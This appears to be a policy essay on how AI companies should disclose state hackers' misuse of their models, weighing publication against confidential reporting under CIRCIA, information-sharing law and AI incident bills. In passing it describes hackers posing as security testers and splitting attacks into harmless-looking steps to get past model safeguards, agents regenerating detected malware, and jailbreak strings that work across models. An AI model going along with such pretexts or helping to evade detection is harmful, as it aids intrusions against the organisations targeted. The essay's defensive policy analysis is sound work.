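Detection methods are the most dangerous details to publish, because knowing how a detection system works can help an attacker avoid it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) calls this problem "transferability". The paper is about AI research in general, but its description fits the spelling mistake in the invented case.

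Descriptions of techniques are harder to judge. The hackers already know their own methods, so defenders and other hackers learn the most from a description. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication helps attackers most when they are skilled enough to use an idea but not to discover it themselves. TechRadar's *What happens when we unmask the hackers?* mentions a published method of stealing credentials that other groups later adopted. A company can reduce the risk of copying by describing what the hackers asked the model to do without printing the prompts that worked. It can also report many cases together, as Anthropic did in its study of 832 banned accounts, so that no single group learns much about how the company caught it.

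### What AI changes

Hackers have traditionally used a piece of malware until defenders learned to detect it, then spent time and money on a new version. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that AI had "inverted the cost back onto defenders", because the Russian group's agents could rebuild detected malware automatically. It added that capable hackers could now, "at least in theory", rebuild malware faster than defenders could respond.

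If this becomes common, file fingerprints will be useful for a much shorter time, and keeping them secret will help defenders little once security products use them. The group's agents reacted when a security product recognised the malware, which can happen as easily after a private tip as after a public report. Secrecy would still protect a detection method that runs only inside the AI company, where the hackers cannot test against it.

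Hackers can also switch to a model that no company monitors. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* (2026), a newsletter essay, says that AI companies' records are the clearest evidence of how attackers use AI, and that defenders will likely lose some of it. It predicts that attackers will move to open models on their own computers if those models become about as cost-effective as hosted ones, if the safeguards on hosted models become too restrictive, or if most attacks do not need the best models.

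Publication might speed up this move by reminding hackers that the company is watching, but the ban itself gives them a stronger reason to leave. The GTG-1002 report did not drive every hacker away, since Anthropic has cases that date from after it appeared, including the Russian one. Those cases are weak evidence of the report's overall effect, because groups that left would not appear in Anthropic's records.

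Publication may also help hackers who want to be seen, as Cisco researcher Tiffany Saade suspected the GTG-1002 hackers did. She told CyberScoop that China might have been sending Washington a message that its hackers could do what everyone feared. In that case, Anthropic delivered the message by publishing. The idea has some precedent, since one expert told the Columbia students that Russia treated public exposure as free publicity. But the GTG-1002 hackers lied to the model about who they were and split their attacks into innocent-looking pieces, and they would not have needed to work so hard to avoid being caught if they wanted to be.

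### How professionals disclose software flaws

Security professionals already have a procedure for publishing information that attackers could use. It is called coordinated vulnerability disclosure, and it usually works like this:

1. A finder, often an outside researcher, reports a flaw privately to the company that makes the software.
2. The maker confirms the flaw and starts work on a fix. If it does not respond, the finder can ask a neutral coordinator for help.
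3. The two sides agree on a publication date, or the finder sets a deadline.
4. The maker releases the fix and urges users to install it.
5. The finder publishes the technical details, ideally after most users have done so.

Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, sets some of the best-known deadlines for fixing them. A maker gets 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if hackers are already exploiting it. If the maker meets the deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details. In July 2025 it also began to announce, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire. These announcements alert companies that rely on the product but leave out the technical details that would show attackers what to exploit.

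The waiting period matters because attackers move quickly. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* found that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its mass exploitation had fallen from weeks to days. Criminals were using one flaw, in the web software React, to install cryptocurrency miners within about 48 hours of its disclosure.

### Where the comparison fails

The procedure depends on a fix and a deadline, and the misuse of an AI model often has neither.

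| | Software flaw | Misuse by state hackers |
|---|---|---|
| **Who finds it** | Often someone outside the company | Usually the AI company itself |
| **What the company can do** | Release a fix that removes the flaw | Close accounts and improve safeguards, while the hackers remain free to try again |
| **What attackers may not know** | That the flaw exists | How much defenders know about them |
| **When publication becomes safer** | After users install the fix | After victims have searched their networks and the hackers have abandoned the servers |

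Shevlane and Dafoe explain that publishing a flaw is less attractive when the fix is expensive. Software makers can often write a fix within weeks, and it removes the flaw completely and can reach users automatically. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, a flaw that a landlord has to pay for new locks to fix.

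An AI company cannot completely remove some weaknesses in its safeguards without making its model less useful to defenders. The GTG-1002 hackers, for example, claimed to be security testers, and a model that refused everyone who said so would also refuse real testers. The company can still look for other signs of an attack.

The lack of an outside deadline is a bigger problem. A researcher who finds a software flaw can publish it if the maker stalls, but an AI company that finds misuse of its own model can wait as long as it likes, and outsiders may never learn of the misuse. Occasionally another firm sees the same hackers, as Volexity did in the phishing case that OpenAI reported, but it cannot publish prompts it does not have. In response to Anthropic's September report, David Agranovich of Google wrote, "If we don’t incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they’ll stop,"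 as quoted by Martin.

A company could adopt Project Zero's practice of early notice by announcing that state hackers had misused its model, naming the affected sectors, and committing to a date for publishing the indicators. That would have answered part of the criticism of the GTG-1002 report while giving victims time to search their systems, though nobody could force the company to keep to the date.

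### Where the comparison holds

The procedure for software flaws works much better when one trick defeats several companies' models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of text that could get past the safeguards of models from different companies, and they told the companies before publishing. An AI company that discovers state hackers using such a trick can likewise describe it privately to its rivals, give them time to test their models, and then publish a general account. That period should be short, because the hackers already have the trick and can use it elsewhere.

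The procedure also applies directly when hackers use a model to find or exploit unknown flaws in other people's software, as the Hunan group and the French-speaking activist did. If the AI company can see such a flaw in its records, it can report the flaw to the software's maker as an outside finder. Project Zero's seven-day deadline would be the natural one to follow if hackers are already using the flaw.

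Researchers have tried to extend the procedure to AI before. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., June 2024) proposed an early-warning system for dangerous abilities in AI models, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Developers and outside researchers would report these abilities to a coordinator in the US government, which would alert the agencies and companies best placed to respond before the public found out. Although the proposal covered models' abilities rather than their misuse by particular hackers, it would have given AI companies a government contact responsible for passing warnings on.

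The proposal was meant to build on a reporting requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Congress does not appear to have created the coordinator. The Gold Eagle clearinghouse has a similar structure, but its stated task covers only software flaws.

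## Would confidential reporting to government serve better than publication?

US law already contains a model for confidential reporting. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require many organisations in sectors such as energy, health care and telecoms to tell CISA about serious attacks. The duty has not started because it depends on a final rule from CISA. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024, missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it, and sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), and the rule does not appear to have come out since. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report.

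The final text is not public either. The law firm Wiley lists the main issues companies may still want to lobby on, including who must report and which incidents count, in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026). But the act itself sets the basic design.

### What CIRCIA requires

The US *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022* requires a covered organisation to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The organisation must describe the damage, the attackers' methods and anything it knows about who they are, and send updates until the incident is over. If it doesn't report, CISA can request the information and then issue a subpoena.

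The organisation gets legal protection in return. The relevant part of the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government* works like this:

- Journalists and competitors cannot obtain the report under freedom-of-information laws, and CISA must hide the victim's identity when it passes information to infrastructure operators or the public.
- Federal agencies may use the report only for listed purposes, such as cybersecurity, preventing specific threats of serious harm, and prosecuting the attackers.
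- Regulators may not use it to punish the organisation, unless they have agreed to accept CISA reports in place of their own. They may still draw on it when they write new security rules.
- Nobody can sue the organisation for having reported, or use the report as evidence in court. Customers can still sue over the break-in itself and demand the organisation's ordinary records.

CISA shares information from confidential reports outside the agency. It has to share each report with other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. If the threat is ongoing, it must immediately look for indicators that it can anonymise and send to "appropriate stakeholders". It also briefs congressional leaders every month and publishes an anonymised summary every quarter.

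### Who would have to report an AI-assisted attack?

CIRCIA places the duty to report on the organisation that "experiences" the incident. When hackers use an AI company's model against someone else, the company is a witness and the supplier of one of the hackers' tools, but nobody has broken into its systems.

A large AI company may still be a covered organisation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that information technology is one of the 16 critical sectors, and that the act may reach companies that participate in a sector without being critical infrastructure. The proposed rule would affect more than 300,000 organisations, according to an analysis on the legal site JD Supra. But the rule defines a serious incident in terms of harm to the organisation's own systems, so an AI company would have to report a thief who got into its network but not a customer who attacked a telecoms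 operator using its AI.

In the invented case of the six accounts, suppose the shipbuilder and both telecoms operators are American and the ministry is foreign. The hackers got into the shipbuilder and one operator but failed to get into the other.

| Party | Would it have to report? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms operator that the hackers entered | Probably | It suffered a break-in. The AI company's warning might start the 72 hours, if it gave the operator reason to believe that the break-in had happened. |
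| Telecoms operator that kept them out | No | The act excludes events that threaten a system without actually harming it. |
| Shipbuilder | Probably, if the final rule covers it | The answer may depend on its size and on its work for the military. |
| Foreign ministry | No | CIRCIA covers critical infrastructure in the United States. |
| AI company | No | The hackers used its product and left its network alone. |

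The AI company has the widest view of such an attack but no duty to report it. GTG-1002 targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful, so CISA would have received at most a handful of reports from victims. It would have received even fewer about GTG-20006, since most of that group's targets were in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

The reports might not mention AI, because victims usually cannot see how the hackers prepared the attack. CISA's new reporting form, released on 9 November, asks about techniques in MITRE ATT&CK terms. That will help CISA connect attacks on different victims, but most victims still won't be able to describe the hackers' prompts.

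The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's September report spent a month using access keys stolen from other customers, who had therefore been compromised themselves. A covered organisation in that position would have to report the compromise only if the loss was substantial, and an unexpected bill for AI services probably wouldn't qualify.

Publication can also affect a victim's legal position. CIRCIA allows CISA to rely on public reporting when it suspects that an organisation has failed to report an incident. If an AI company published enough detail to identify a victim, CISA could ask that victim why it had not reported the incident. This is another reason for AI companies to tell victims well before publishing.

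### What an AI company can report voluntarily

Any organisation may report an incident to CISA voluntarily, and CIRCIA extends its protections to voluntary reports. An AI company could use this route, but the law's wording doesn't fit its situation well. CISA must hide the identity of "the victim who reported the information", but here the AI company would be reporting, not the victim. The ban on regulatory use of reports protects "the covered entity", which may mean only the organisation under attack. An AI company that expects a regulator to ask why its safeguards failed would want clearer protection.

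CIRCIA also leaves in place the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what some online services may disclose about their customers' communications. If that act applies to a chatbot, the company can hand over prompts only under one of the act's exceptions.

The 2015 information-sharing act fits better because it protects the sharing of indicators no matter who was attacked. It shields companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators with the federal government or with each other, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). The antitrust protection is useful to rival AI companies that want to share information about customers they have banned. The U.S. Code also exempts shared indicators from state disclosure laws and bars state regulators from using them against a company's lawful activity.

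The eleven server addresses in the invented case are clearly indicators, but it is less clear that an account of how the hackers deceived the model would count as one. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, through which companies exchange threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that the existing definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He would still like Congress to add new ones, such as a definition of distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers.

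The act's other weakness is that it keeps expiring. Its original ten-year term ended in September 2025, and since then Congress has alternately let it lapse and extended it briefly through funding bills. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* that the latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. On 30 November, Congress had still not passed another funding bill, although one senator expected a stopgap lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Earlier stopgaps renewed the act, so the next one probably will too.

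A long renewal has support in both parties. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a letter from 35 business groups asking for ten more years. The House included a ten-year renewal in its annual defence bill, but the Senate did not. Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, wants Congress to restrict the government's contacts with social media companies before renewing the law.

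Daniel has not seen "too much change" in information sharing as a result, but he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. His members had already decided to share before the uncertainty began, so they are the least likely to stop. Many AI companies are more like the new organisations he is worried about.

A company that does not want to rely on the 2015 act can use CISA's Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program, which rests on a 2002 law. That law protects information about the security of critical infrastructure that a company submits voluntarily, including the company's identity. The company must mark the document with a set statement. State and local governments that receive the information may generally use it only to protect infrastructure or to investigate and prosecute crimes. The programme would suit a warning about the telecoms operators,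 but much less so a warning about a think tank or a foreign ministry, because neither is obviously critical infrastructure.

CISA is also building ANCHOR-CI, a new structure for coordinating with industry, as Geller (2026) reported in September in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*. A council of this kind could discuss in general terms how state hackers use models. To share a list of victims, a company would still want a channel with its own legal protection.

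### Rules written for AI companies

Several newer laws and bills put a duty on the AI company, but they were written mostly to address dangerous models rather than customers who misuse a model.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), Representative Nathaniel Moran's US House bill, would require developers of the most capable models to report certain events to the Commerce Department within seven days. If a report described an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the department would have 48 hours to inform congressional leaders. A developer that failed to report could be fined up to $2 million a day.

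The bill does not list misuse by state hackers. The nearest item is "capabilities" that could materially help offensive cyber operations on a scale that threatens national security. Anthropic could have reported GTG-1002 under that item, since the model did most of the tactical work. OpenAI's phishing case would probably not qualify, because OpenAI concluded that its model had given the hackers no new capabilities. It is also unclear whether a developer that had already reported a capability would have to report the next group that used it.

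Another item covers a model that tries to obtain unauthorised access to systems. The rest of the clause is about models that escape their operators' control, and these hackers were in control of theirs, though a lawyer could argue that the item includes an agent breaking into a ministry on a hacker's orders.

The clause on near misses applies when harm was likely and only something unrelated to the developer's safeguards prevented it. Oddly, a developer might therefore have to report hackers whom a victim's firewall had stopped, but not those the developer had caught and banned itself. The Commerce Department could fix these problems by adding misuse to the list through a rule. The required contents of a report already include any "known or suspected threat actor", so Moran evidently gave some thought to attackers.

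The bill's confidentiality terms resemble CIRCIA's and in some ways protect developers more. No government could use a report to regulate the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty or respond to a risk. But the bill has no equivalent of CIRCIA's quarterly summaries, and it does not require the department to send indicators to defenders. The department could share reports with intelligence and law enforcement agencies, but the information might not reach anyone else.

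The FRONTIER Act, another bill in Congress, would also create a confidential reporting channel. Its value in cases of state hacking would likewise depend on whether a developer could use it to report an attack on somebody else.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI, already in force, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and keeps the report out of public records. The definition is narrow. It mainly covers deaths and injuries, models that deceive their developers, and catastrophes that could harm more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack counts towards such a catastrophe if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. GTG-1002 would not qualify, because it stole data and a person approved each serious step. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, sets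 a 72-hour limit but is also aimed at catastrophic harm, so neither law covers ordinary espionage.

### What government could do with the reports

A company can tell the government things it would not publish. Klein said that Anthropic had evidence about GTG-1002's sponsor that he could not divulge, and Anthropic did not name the organisations that the hackers had targeted. A confidentiality rule could let an official see both the evidence and the names. The official could then publicly confirm the attribution, which is one of the things Bell wanted and which private sharing between companies cannot provide.

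Confidentiality also protects victims and investigations. The APT1 hackers began removing their tools from victims' networks the morning after Mandiant published its report. If Mandiant had given the same indicators to government alone, investigators could have searched those networks before the hackers removed their tools. An AI company gains less from secrecy once it has banned the hackers' accounts, because the ban has already warned them.

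The best argument for a government channel is that an agency could combine evidence from several companies. Suppose the hackers in the invented case had also used two other AI companies' models, one to translate stolen documents and one to write phishing emails. Each company would see only part of the operation, perhaps too little to report publicly. An agency that received all three reports could match the payment details and compare the server addresses with secret intelligence. Industry groups such as the Frontier Model Forum could also match details across reports, but they don't have the secret intelligence.

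This only works if the agency has enough staff, and the record so far is discouraging. More than four years after Congress passed CIRCIA, its reporting requirement is still not in force. The proposed AI-ISAC has not launched, and experts doubted the government's promises about Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA had sent fewer alerts over the past year, which he blamed on lower "staffing and dollars". CISA was close to filling hundreds of vacancies in September, so its output may recover. These failures reflect a lack of capacity rather than a flaw in confidential reporting, but a company that has to warn victims this week cannot wait for the agency to hire.

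### What everyone else would lose

Small defenders would lose the most if confidential reports replaced publication. A university with no security supplier can read Anthropic's September report and search its own records for the indicators. Under CIRCIA, it would rely on CISA considering it an "appropriate stakeholder" to receive them. The quarterly summary would come too late for many server addresses to be useful. Because the summary has to combine and anonymise findings, it might describe state hackers' increasing use of AI agents without including anything to search for.

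However, CISA could send anonymised indicators to defenders much sooner than the roughly seven weeks Anthropic took after its investigation to publish the GTG-1002 report. Publication's advantage is that it provides more detail and more people can use it.

Confidential reporting would also prevent outsiders from checking the company's claims. Beaumont and Easterly could criticise the 2025 report because it was public, and the 2026 report included much of what they had said was missing. An official reading a confidential report might have the same doubts, but other companies would not learn from them. The public would find it harder to notice if a company exaggerated a threat to win favourable regulation, or played one down to protect its sales.

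Companies can report to government confidentially and also publish. According to Martin, Anthropic said it had shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate" in the cases it made public in September. A law requiring confidential reports could still allow companies to publish, and neither CIRCIA nor Moran's bill appears to prohibit it.

### Would companies stop sharing?

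David Agranovich warns that companies will stop sharing unless someone rewards or requires it. His warning deserves some weight because he was Russia director at the US National Security Council and founded the team at Meta that disrupts hostile operations before he moved to Google. But Google publishes such reports, so he has an interest in their being received more favorably.

He expected some headlines to say that hackers had used Claude but leave out that the public knew this only because Anthropic had investigated. A company that looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds can therefore look worse than a rival that doesn't look. His warning has not yet come true, because the companies have kept publishing. Anthropic released a more detailed report in 2026 than in 2025, and Google and OpenAI continued their own series.

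Mandatory publication would answer part of his complaint, because readers would expect misuse at every company and a single report would be less embarrassing. But companies can only publish what they find, so those with the best investigators would have to publish the most, and a company could publish less by investigating less. A strict deadline could also force companies to publish live server addresses before victims had searched for them.

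Mandatory confidential reporting avoids the headlines and the early warning to hackers, but it also depends on developers looking for misuse. Moran's seven-day reporting period begins when a developer "knows, or reasonably believes" that a reportable event has occurred, and a developer that never checks will rarely know. CIRCIA has less of this problem because victims often discover an attack through the damage it does. An AI company may suffer no damage when hackers misuse its model, and it earns money from their subscriptions. A reporting duty for AI companies would therefore need to cover how they look for misuse as well as what they find.

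Legal protection would do little to prevent unfair headlines, but it would help companies whose lawyers may advise against handing over customers' conversations or talking to competitors. Daniel's experience suggests that this protection matters most for companies that have not yet begun to share information. A permanent version of the 2015 act, with definitions that clearly include the misuse of AI models, would remove the legal obstacle without requiring anyone to report.

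Agranovich did not say which of these he wanted, and "incentivize (or require)" could cover any of them. His argument supports a duty to report confidentially more than a duty to publish, because the drawback he worried about was bad publicity. But he made the argument while praising a public report, and a company that had met its legal duty in private might decide it no longer needed to publish.
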